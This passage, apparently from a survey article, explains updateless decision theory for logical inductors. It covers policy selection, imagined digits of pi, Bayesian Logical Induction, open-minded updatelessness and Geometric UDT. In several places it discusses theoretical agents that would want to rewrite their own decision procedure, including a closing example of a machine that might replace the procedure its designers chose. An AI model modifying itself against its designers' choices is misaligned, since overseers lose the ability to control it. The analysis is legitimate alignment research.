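The second obstacle is that the agent isn't updateless about what its inductor has learned. In Garrabrant's example, the agent knows a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor doesn't know it. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets up to $100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

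The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. With an accurate predictor, this earns $5 half the time and $110 the other half, an average of $57.50. An agent that acts on its latest prices takes the $10 in both cases and averages about $10. When the bit is 0, the bonus isn't available, and when the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0.

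Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. An employee who knows of no merger may still decline to comment, so that her silence won't reveal a merger when there is one. She accepts a small disadvantage when she has no secret in order to protect the secrets she might have had. Poker players do something similar when they bet on weak hands.

A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior over the bit and using it to choose a policy. A logical inductor's prices don't come from conditionalizing on a prior, so its user has no such prior to go back to.

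Garrabrant had already tried to supply such a prior, using what he called universal inductors. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s without being given any theorems. Its probabilities obey the laws of probability at every stage, so its user can condition on new information. To reason about arithmetic, she matches each position in the string with a sentence, lets 1 stand for "true", and conditions on the theorems she has proved. Garrabrant hoped that an agent could choose its policy before conditioning and then apply the policy to whatever theorems it found.

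The attempt failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is reasoning in, which is different from uncertainty about the result of a computation. A short program can produce the digits of pi. A string that matches pi for a million places and then differs needs a longer program, so a universal inductor gives it a lower probability. After seeing enough digits, a universal inductor that has run for long enough can predict later ones, even if it was never given any arithmetic. If an agent went back to this prior in order to escape its knowledge of the digit, it could still predict the digit.

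### Choosing a policy at an early stage

Demski proposed a way around these obstacles in December 2017, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent uses the same logical inductor at two stages. It first runs the inductor to an early stage, f(n), and uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes in the prices at a later stage, n, and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n, gives the prices to the program and does what the program prescribes. In symbols, it picks the policy π with the highest value of

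E_f(n)(u | I select π),

and then performs the act π(P_n), where P_n stands for the prices at stage n.

The early stage can't foresee those prices, but it can choose a policy such as "take whichever act the later prices favour" and leave most of the thinking to the later stage. In the mugging, the two policies that matter are "pay if the digit turns out to be even" and "refuse whatever it turns out to be".

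The agent occasionally tries another policy to learn what results it would get. The early stage can't predict these trials, but other agents that compute for longer can. This partly answers Garrabrant's complaint about random trials. *Predictable Exploration*, which introduced the two-stage idea, points out that in Newcomb's problem an agent needs to know what happens when it takes one box predictably. The list of policies has to grow slowly, because if the agent compared too many at once, the one that looked best might be one whose value it had badly overestimated.

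Suppose the inductor needs until day 50,000 to compute Omega's digit. On day 1,000 it assigns probability 0.5 to the digit being even, so an agent that chooses its policy then will choose to pay, and will keep to this policy after learning that the digit is 8. If the agent waited until day 55,000 to choose, the probability would be close to 1 and it would choose to refuse. With these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the probability of an even digit is below about 0.99, so the agent doesn't have to be completely ignorant of the digit when it chooses.

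An agent can also choose its policy too soon. On day 10 the inductor has barely started, and its prices can be almost anything. It might happen to price "the digit is even" at 0.999:

| Day on which the agent chooses its policy | Probability that the digit is even | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999, for no good reason | −$89.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 55,000 | 0.999, after computing it | −$89.90 |

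The function f therefore sets how updateless the agent is. Suppose f(n) is the square root of n. At stage one million, the agent chooses its policy with prices from stage 1,000. If f(n) is instead the base-2 logarithm of n, it uses prices from about stage 20. It will pay even when the digit is fairly easy to compute, but a stage-20 inductor has also learned very little about Omega, money or anything else. If prices only become sensible at around stage 1,000, the agent using the logarithm won't have sensible prices to work with until n has more than 300 digits.

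Demski regards this as a trade-off. An agent that wants to pay for easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously when it chooses its policy. *Predictable Exploration* recommends making decisions at the earliest stage where they can be made sensibly, but admits that it isn't clear what "sensibly" means. A commenter on Demski's post warns that an AI system that is too updateless might hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that is too updateful might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

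Adding more stages doesn't remove the problem. An agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose a policy, and so on, but someone would still have to decide which stage comes first.

Policy selection does well on several other problems. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing power than the agent, an agent that acts on its latest prices can work out exactly what the predictor did, so it takes both boxes. A good predictor learns to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent using policy selection settles on one-boxing before it can work out the prediction, and the predictor fills the box if it has enough computing power to reproduce that early choice. An agent using policy selection also takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem and refuses to pay in the termite case.

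The method fails at the Troll Bridge, according to a proof sketch that Demski hadn't checked in detail. A slower f only delays the failure, because any early stage that keeps growing will eventually find the proof that crossing is a mistake. The policy is also fixed once chosen. The agent can keep thinking about what to do under the policy, but not about whether the policy is good, unless the policy provides for this. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only with a well-chosen f and gives no guidance on choosing one.

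### Imagining a different digit

By 2018, some people working on these problems doubted that an agent could be fully updateless about logic. An agent that uses policy selection doesn't have to work out what it would mean for the digit to be different, but Omega may have to in order to make his prediction.

Suppose the digit of pi is odd, and Omega wants to know what an agent would do if it were even. Omega simulates the agent and changes the digit in the simulation. But the agent's inductor contains traders that compute pi in many ways. Some use methods nobody has discovered yet, some hide the calculation inside another one, and some check their own work and report an error if anything has changed. To fool all of them, Omega would have to change everything connected with pi, then everything connected with that, and eventually all of mathematics.

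Omega might change only the most obvious calculations. Suppose two agents update on what they compute and give the same answers in the real world. The first computes pi in a way that Omega fails to notice. In Omega's simulation, it still finds that the digit is odd, realizes that the situation is imaginary, and agrees to pay because this costs it nothing. The second uses a method that Omega does change, so it concludes that the digit is even and refuses. Omega then gives the first agent $10,000 and the second nothing, although they differ only in how they compute pi. Under the fairness assumptions behind the tiling theorems, a problem shouldn't reward an agent for how it calculates.

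The doubters concluded that counterfactual muggings that use a digit of pi are about influencing what a predictor computes, and that an agent needn't care about impossible worlds for their own sake. They also gave a partial answer to what the prior should know, saying that before choosing a policy, an agent should learn every fact that stays the same when the predictor imagines a different digit.

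For example, suppose an odd digit earns $2 and an even one costs $1. A clue is right 75% of the time and is equally likely to point to odd or even. An agent that ignores the clue and always pays averages $0.50. If the clue points to odd, paying is worth (0.75 × $2) − (0.25 × $1) = $1.25, and if it points to even, paying is worth −$0.25. An agent that pays only when the clue points to odd therefore averages about $0.63. This works only if Omega keeps the clue the same in his simulation. The general proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors.

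One reply to these doubts is a version of the mugging in which Omega never has to imagine false mathematics. At first nobody can compute the digit, and later everybody can. Before he can compute it, Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be even. If it turns out to be odd, he gives the agent $10 with probability q. An agent that he knows will pay can expect (0.5 × $10) − (0.5 × $1) = $4.50, and one that he knows will refuse can expect nothing.

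The reply seems right, because Omega is only making a conditional prediction about something he doesn't know yet, as anyone might. The doubts are still serious for a predictor who already knows the digit, but they don't show that an agent should always update on its calculations.

### What counts as an observation

Soto and Demski returned to the problem in 2023 and set out extra conditions on a logical inductor that let them define a version of updateless decision theory for it. In a 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues say that this version was "not a very good one" and did not lead to a tiling theorem. They describe the remaining obstacles and sketch some possible solutions.

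The most basic obstacle is that an inductor's early beliefs are close to arbitrary. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should do what it would have committed to beforehand, which is a poor policy if it had hardly begun to think at the time. Demski and colleagues hope to reduce this problem by having the agent act as if it had updated, except where its choice makes a real difference to other branches.

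To tell those cases apart, the agent needs a set of possible observations, exactly one of which will occur. It is hard to say what a woman has observed after thinking about a digit for an hour. She may have proved nothing about it, yet her confidence has changed because she has tried a few methods and noticed a pattern. A list of the statements she knows would leave out this progress. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole state of belief as the observation, so a policy assigns an act to every complete set of prices the inductor might have.

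That creates a problem of size, because at any stage an inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that writes out all of those prices is far longer than any of them. If the inductor prices 1,000 sentences to three decimal places, the prices alone take up 3,000 digits, even without the sentences they belong to. The inductor hasn't yet assigned a probability to any sentence that long, so the agent can't weight its possible future belief states by how likely they are. Policy selection works without these weights because, at its early stage, the agent reasons about short programs and can refer to "the prices at stage n" without writing them out.

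### Bayesian Logical Induction

In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat proposed a solution called Bayesian Logical Induction. It relies on the fact that the logical induction criterion constrains only "small" sentences, the ones that traders can trade on a given day. The remaining "large" sentences can have any probabilities, and the result is still a logical inductor.

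Eisenstat uses this freedom to give probabilities to sentences of the form "tomorrow's price list will be L". He starts with an inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability, and rounds them so that only finitely many lists are possible each day. For any sentence H, he then requires that

P_today(H | tomorrow's list is L) = L(H),

P_today(H) = Σ_L P_today(tomorrow's list is L) × L(H).

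L(H) is the price of H on list L. The first line is the stronger version of the reflection principle, applied to a complete set of beliefs. Under the second line, today's price must equal the average of the prices that might replace it. If the agent conditions on the lists for two different days, the later list takes precedence.

Suppose today's price for "the digit is even" is 0.5, and tomorrow's list will put it at either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, as the second line requires. If tomorrow's list puts it at 0.9, the inductor reaches that price by conditionalizing on the sentence that describes the list. A change that came from hours of calculation now has the form of a Bayesian update on an observation. This would give the agent a prior to go back to when it chooses a policy, which Garrabrant said it lacked when describing the second obstacle.

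Demski and colleagues argue briefly that the result is still a logical inductor, because rounding is the only change to the prices of the small sentences. They don't work out how quickly the rounding has to become more precise. The method also requires the inductor's list of theorems to eventually include each day's actual prices, so it can't convert every logical inductor.

An inductor could also meet Eisenstat's requirements in a useless way, by giving probability 1 to tomorrow's list being identical to today's. Any change in its prices would then have probability 0, so the inductor couldn't conditionalize on it. Its small beliefs might even predict that some prices will change while its large beliefs rule this out. Demski and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposal is incomplete and that large sentences need further constraints.

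An updateless agent also has to estimate what would happen if its policy assigned a certain act to a certain belief state, and sentences about this are large as well. Soto proposed a condition called universal instantiation to connect them with the small sentences the agent understands. If the agent believes that something holds for every case, it should believe it at least as strongly for each particular case, however long the description:

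P(φ(c)) ≥ P(for every x, φ(x)).

For example, the agent might be 90% confident that if the digit is odd, Omega will reward it if it would pay in every belief state where it knows the digit is even. This sentence is short, so the inductor can assign it a probability. But the agent needs to evaluate paying in one particular belief state, whose description might be enormously long. If the agent is also 90% confident that Omega predicts its act correctly in every belief state, universal instantiation makes it at least 90% confident that Omega does so in that one.

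Demski and colleagues suggest a further condition, that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that some version of these conditions, together with Eisenstat's construction, would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that learns by thinking, and would lead to a better tiling theorem. Universal instantiation extends foolish general beliefs to particular cases as readily as it extends sensible ones, so an agent that began with a bad opinion of Omega would carry it into every belief state it considered.

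## Proposals that let the prior change

An updateless agent keeps its prior even when that prior includes a bad opinion of Omega or gives too much weight to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward updateful behaviour on Earth. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an encyclopedia entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes a compromise in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. People have proposed several ways to do this. Other proposals keep the prior fixed but restrict what it may contain.

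### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

Macé, Clifton and Kollin made the first proposal in *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023). They asked what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of something new. For example, someone playing a board game might discover a rule halfway through that she didn't know. She can't conditionalize on the rule because it had never occurred to her, so she hadn't assigned it any probability.

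A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan, though it can't if the new rule forbids a move the plan calls for. An open-minded agent writes a new prior that covers the new possibility, using the probabilities it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those that fit what it has already done. Ordinary evidence doesn't change the prior, so the woman facing Omega still pays when the coin lands tails, because she always knew that it might.

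Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken. A predictor either dares or swerves, and Alice sees his move before she makes her own. He predicts her response and dares only if she would swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and they crash. Her best policy is to dare no matter what he does, because he will then swerve.

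But he dares. It now occurs to Alice that some predictors might be crazy and dare regardless of what she would do. Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have given to his being crazy from the start. A policy of always daring is worth −10c, since she crashes only if he is crazy. A policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1, since even a sane predictor will then dare. If c is 0.5, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If c were below 0.1, she would dare and risk the crash. An updateful Alice would swerve whatever c was, because he has already dared and crashing is worse than swerving.

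Alice's open-mindedness lets others exploit her. A sane predictor can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a variant of Alice that ignores a new idea whenever acting on it would let someone exploit her, but this variant crashes into every crazy predictor she meets. No agent can always avoid exploitation and also always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. Macé and colleagues think following that policy matters more than avoiding exploitation.

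The theory doesn't specify what the new prior should be. One suggestion, reverse Bayesianism, is to preserve the ratios between the old probabilities. If someone thought rain twice as likely as snow, she should still think so after she first thinks of hail. This doesn't determine how likely she should think hail is, and critics point out that thinking of hail might itself be a reason to change her mind about rain and snow.

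Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revise their priors when they discover better principles for setting them, but leave the details to later work. The Lizard World problem calls for this second kind of revision. An agent that has already thought of the lizards can't remove them from its prior by thinking of something else, so it would have to decide that its principles had given them too much weight.

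### Learning which prior is right

Demski defends this kind of revision with a thought experiment in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Suppose people know exactly what they value, can build a working updateless machine, and only have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the machine will sacrifice things they care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in. If it contains too much knowledge, the machine will turn down bargains they want it to accept. They would like to give it their own prior, but they don't know exactly what it is.

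Say they have narrowed the prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, with even odds, and the machine can find out which is right. P₁ gives Lizard World no chance, while P₂ gives it one chance in a million, with a reward of $20 billion for refusing Omega. Averaged over the two priors, the expected reward for refusing is $10,000, which is more than the $4,950 expected from a policy of paying. A machine that is updateless about which prior is right will therefore refuse Omega, even after it learns that P₁ is right. People whose prior is P₁ would want the machine to learn this first and then make updateless decisions using P₁.

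Demski thinks people, like this machine, are still working out which prior to use, so they shouldn't be fully updateless either. He describes this as uncertainty about which beliefs they endorse, rather than which beliefs they have.

A prior must then be correct by some standard. For coins, Demski suggests that a flip is fair if it fits naturally into a sequence with about half heads and no other pattern that he could exploit with his limited intelligence. Lizard World has no obvious equivalent, since nobody can observe a sequence of worlds and count how many contain lizards.

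One reader doubted that the argument needed a new decision theory. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An ordinary updateless agent will do the calculation if it has time and otherwise open neither. Demski replied that the difficulty arises only when some hypotheses assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false, or make their payoffs depend on it. This is true of the lizards' reward but not of the envelopes.

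The proposal also brings back the conflict between earlier and later selves. While the machine still gives the two priors even odds, it expects to do better by refusing Omega whatever it learns, so it would pay to stop its later self from switching to P₁. In 2024, Demski could answer that nobody had proved that updateless agents would not modify themselves either. Demski and colleagues have since sketched such results, which weakens this answer, though the results need strong assumptions. His other answer, which still applies, is that an agent with a broad prior may want to rewrite itself simply because the prior is bad, in which case that wish is little evidence against the new procedure.

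Soto's warning about dangerous information applies here too, because others could exploit an agent whose behaviour depends on which prior it comes to endorse. Demski is willing to assume this problem away to get clean results, as long as the theory behaves reasonably when the assumption is false.

### Limiting the influence of other branches

Another approach to learning keeps updateless decision theory unchanged and builds into the prior Demski's assumption that branches have limited influence on each other. One way to make this precise is to measure how much each act influences an outcome in another branch and require that these influences sum to at most 1.

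In one example, Earth and Lizard World are equally likely. On Earth, Omega offers a mugging with a new coin every week, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950 each time. In Lizard World, the agent gets a single reward of $495,000 if it would always refuse on Earth. An agent that follows UDT 1.0 judges one act at a time. If it expects to refuse in all the other weeks, paying in any one week would cost it the whole reward, so each week's choice has an influence of 1. The agent therefore refuses every week, although over enough weeks it would earn more on average by always paying.

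Now suppose the influences can't add up to more than 1. The lizards' reward outweighs Omega's offer only in a week whose influence is above 0.01, since 0.01 × $495,000 = $4,950. There must be fewer than a hundred such weeks, and in all the others the agent pays. It still takes into account that Omega's coin could have landed the other way, because each new coin connects one act to one reward.

This limit wouldn't rule out the endless mugging, in which Omega keeps using the same coin. Each of Omega's rewards depends on a single payment, so each satisfies the limit on its own. To rule out that case, the prior also has to limit how many rewards can depend on one old coin.

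The imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that this amounts to advising people to be deluded, unless reality limits such connections too. Demski concedes, at least for now, that nothing in reality rules out the endless mugging or Lizard World. An agent whose prior excludes them will do worse if it ever meets them.

### Learning mathematics but not physics

In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Vanessa Kosoy says that an agent should keep judging its policy by its prior on questions of physics, but should learn about logic. She draws this distinction because the physical world may contain traps, while an agent that makes a mistake in a calculation can try again. If calculations have no side effects, the agent can safely experiment with mathematics.

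Such an agent starts with a prior about the physical world and a set of hypotheses about the results of various computations. The prior specifies what to expect given those results. The agent runs computations for a while, including simulations of its own plans, and then uses the prior to choose a policy based on the results. With enough computing time, it should do almost as well as if it had known the relevant mathematics from the start.

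The physical prior is "infra-Bayesian", which means that the agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and plan for the worst of them. This allows for things the agent can't model exactly, including itself. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each must be computationally simpler than the agent, and none can describe the agent perfectly.

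Kosoy thinks an agent of this kind will pay in muggings on digits of pi if Omega uses a new digit each time or changes the digit every so often. If Omega uses the same digit forever, the agent will eventually refuse. This is what Demski wanted, but nobody has worked out exactly when the agent would behave like an updateless one.

A coin is different because it belongs to physics. The woman whose coin landed tails would apparently still pay every week, and an agent on Earth would still take Lizard World into account. Kosoy believes her criterion implies something like Eventual Learning, under which an agent eventually acts on each thing it observes, but she hasn't proved this. It seems most likely to hold for mathematics. Soto's doubt about whether learning by thinking can be separated from learning by observing also applies to her proposal.

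### Bargaining between branches

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that an updateless agent could choose its policy by bargaining. The agent would treat the branches, or the hypotheses in its prior, as parties negotiating over what it should do.

A standard method is the Nash bargaining solution. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if negotiations fail, and the solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Maximizing the sum instead could leave one party with no gain if another gained enough. Using the product prevents this because it is zero if any party gains nothing.

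Demski gives a small example. A woman has $500, and Omega makes her five offers that all depend on the same coin. Each time she accepts, she loses $100 if the coin landed tails and gains $10,000 if it landed heads. The fallback is to end up with no money in either branch. If she accepts k offers, the product of her final sums, in units of $100, is (5 − k)(5 + 100k):

| Offers accepted | Final sum on tails | Final sum on heads | Product in units of $100 |
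|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 420 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 615 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 610 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 405 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

So she accepts two. An ordinary updateless agent would accept all five, since each one adds $4,950 to the average, and would expect to finish with $25,250 instead of $10,400. Someone maximizing expected value would be willing to stop after two only if they gave heads a weight of 1/101, or about 1%, because losing $100 on tails then exactly balances gaining $10,000 on heads.

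This fits the intuition that it may be sensible to pay Omega sometimes but not forever. But the result depends on an odd fallback. If the woman turns Omega down, she keeps her $500 in both branches, so that would be a more natural fallback. Compared with it, each offer she accepts loses her $100 on tails and gains her $10,000 on heads. The tails branch can only lose, and the heads branch cannot compensate it, so no bargain forms and she refuses every offer.

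Demski sees this problem, and vaguely imagines that the agent might pay in some muggings as part of a larger bargain that also benefits the branches that pay. The example also has little to do with learning, because the agent in it accepts two offers whether Omega makes them over five weeks or in a single afternoon, no matter how much she learns in between.

### Geometric UDT

In 2025 Demski turned the bargaining idea into a definite proposal, *Geometric UDT*. The agent starts with a prior divided into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. The fallback, π₀, is the policy an updateful agent would follow. The agent then picks the policy π with the highest value of

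Π_i [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π₀)],

where Π_i means that it multiplies the terms for all the hypotheses together. Each term is the expected gain from following π instead of π₀ if that hypothesis is true.

Demski suggests two ways to define the fallback. The agent could use updated probabilities in evidential decision theory, or it could use Thompson sampling, choosing a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and acting as if it were true. In both cases, a hypothesis has more effect on the fallback as the evidence for it grows. Bargaining can only improve on the fallback, so whichever hypothesis is true, the agent can expect to do at least as well as an updateful one.

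In the earlier example, a machine would make rainbows everywhere, even after learning that humans value puppies. If each value system cares equally about both worlds, the fallback of making whatever humans value in each world is worth 100 to the rainbow values and 90 to the puppy values. Making rainbows everywhere would be worth 200 to the rainbow values and 0 to the puppy values. Geometric UDT rejects that policy because the puppy values would lose 90 compared with the fallback. No other policy benefits one value system without harming the other, so the machine finds out what humans value and makes that.

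Sometimes both value systems can gain from a trade. Suppose it is easier to make puppies in the world where humans value rainbows, and rainbows in the world where humans value puppies. Making only puppies in the first world would be worth 180 by the puppy values, and making only rainbows in the second would be worth 200 by the rainbow values. The fallback is still worth 90 and 100, so the trade doubles the value for each, and the product of the gains, 90 × 100 = 9,000, is the highest possible. The machine would therefore fill the humans' world with puppies if it learned that they value rainbows. This is an improvement by the rainbow values because rainbows in the other world count too. But humans who turned out to care only about their own world would get nothing they wanted.

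If bargaining produces a policy that can't be improved for one hypothesis without harming another, that policy maximizes expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, and calls the agent's actual probabilities the honest prior. In the original example, the honest prior gives each value system 50%, while the fair prior gives the puppy values about 53%. At that weight, puppies and rainbows are equally worth making, so the machine has no reason to ignore either.

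### One hypothesis or two

Geometric UDT doesn't specify how to divide the prior, and the division can determine whether the agent pays Omega. Suppose a single hypothesis, that Omega is tossing a fair coin, covers both results. If it is true, the expected value is $4,950 for a policy of paying and $0 for the updateful policy of refusing. The agent therefore pays, unless paying would lower the expected value under another hypothesis.

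Now suppose the agent treats heads and tails as two hypotheses, so paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other. The agent refuses, as it did in the bargain where refusal was the fallback. Its probabilities are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether it averages over the coin before bargaining or bargains over it.

An agent therefore has to put a coin inside a hypothesis if it wants to be updateless about the coin, and use the coin to separate hypotheses if it wants protection from the other branch. Demski asks whether this is related to which facts an agent should be updateless about, but gives no rule for identifying those facts.

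He does suggest a variant that depends less on how the agent divides up the hypotheses, in which the agent raises the gain under each hypothesis to the power of that hypothesis's probability. If the agent splits a hypothesis with probability 0.4 into two identical ones with probability 0.2 each, a gain of g contributes g^0.2 × g^0.2 = g^0.4, as before. In the unweighted product, the gain would count twice. But the variant doesn't help with the coin, because heads and tails have different payoffs, and the agent still loses $100 on tails if it pays.

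The choice of fallback also creates a problem if the agent treats Lizard World as a separate hypothesis. The lizards reward updateful behaviour, so the updateful fallback already earns their reward. Paying Omega on Earth would forfeit that reward, so the agent refuses, however unlikely Lizard World is. The method works better if the lizards reward something else, such as burning money on Earth. An updateful agent on Earth would keep its money, and an agent using Geometric UDT could do the same.

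### Objections and repairs

The reader who had defended making rainbows everywhere still doubted that the machine needed fixing. Demski replied that people would know that Geometric UDT was better according to their true values, whatever those were. That claim is too strong, because if the rainbow values are the true ones, they get 200 when the machine makes rainbows everywhere and only 100 under Geometric UDT. The method guarantees that the true values do at least as well as they would with an updateful machine.

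Another reader thought that people who are unsure of their values want to follow a good process for working out what to value, rather than estimate a hidden fact, so they should build a machine that follows that process too. Someone else proposed telling the machine to make its own outputs match the values it observes, without trying to spread those values everywhere. This would be simpler than bargaining, but it seems to rule out values that extend to other worlds, which Demski wants to allow.

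The formula could also give a terrible policy the highest score, because if a policy is much worse than the fallback under two hypotheses, both gains are negative and their product is positive. The agent can avoid this by considering only policies that are at least as good as the fallback under every hypothesis. The same reader worried that in the weighted version, gains below 1 would give improbable hypotheses more influence. This seems mistaken, because changing the units of a hypothesis's gains multiplies every policy's score by the same number and doesn't change their order.

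Opposed hypotheses cause more trouble. Suppose two hypotheses assign opposite values to outcomes, so that any gain under one is a loss under the other. The agent can then avoid harming either only by leaving both with a gain of zero. This makes the product of the gains zero, even for a policy that would gain 100 under a third hypothesis and lose nothing under the others, so the agent has no reason to prefer that policy to the fallback. A reader asked whether one such pair is enough to make the whole proposal fail, and Demski agreed that it is, unless he had made an error.

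He expects this to be common in machine learning, where the range of hypotheses is often so wide that each one has an opposite. The agent might then bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values. But someone would have to choose the coalition, and the guarantee wouldn't cover any hypothesis left out.

### How the proposals compare

The table compares the proposals on whether the agent pays in a single mugging with a fair coin, whether it eventually learns, and whether it would want to rewrite itself:

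| Proposal | Pays in a single mugging? | Eventually learns? | Wants to rewrite itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded updatelessness | Yes | Only from new ideas or better principles for setting priors | Sometimes, for example if others respond better to a closed-minded agent |
| Learning which prior is right | Yes, if the right prior favours paying | Yes about the prior, but not about every fact | Yes, if it still judges by its earlier mixture of priors |
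| Limited cross-branch dependence | Yes | Yes, if the limits are tight enough | No, if the assumptions of the tiling theorems hold |
| Kosoy's division | Yes | Yes about mathematics, but apparently not about physics in general | Unknown |
| Bargaining with a fallback of zero | Yes, with $500 in hand | No | Yes, if it judges by its honest prior |
| Geometric UDT | Only if the coin lies within one hypothesis | Yes about which hypothesis is true, but not necessarily about facts within it | Yes, if it judges by its honest prior and plain UDT does better |

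The machine with the rainbows shows why the last column matters for Geometric UDT. Under its honest prior, rainbows everywhere are worth 100 and the bargained policy 95, so by that prior it should replace Geometric UDT with plain UDT. Under the fair prior, the two policies are worth the same, so it has no reason to switch. Whether it would keep Geometric UDT therefore depends on which prior it uses to decide, and its designers can't settle that by asking the machine.
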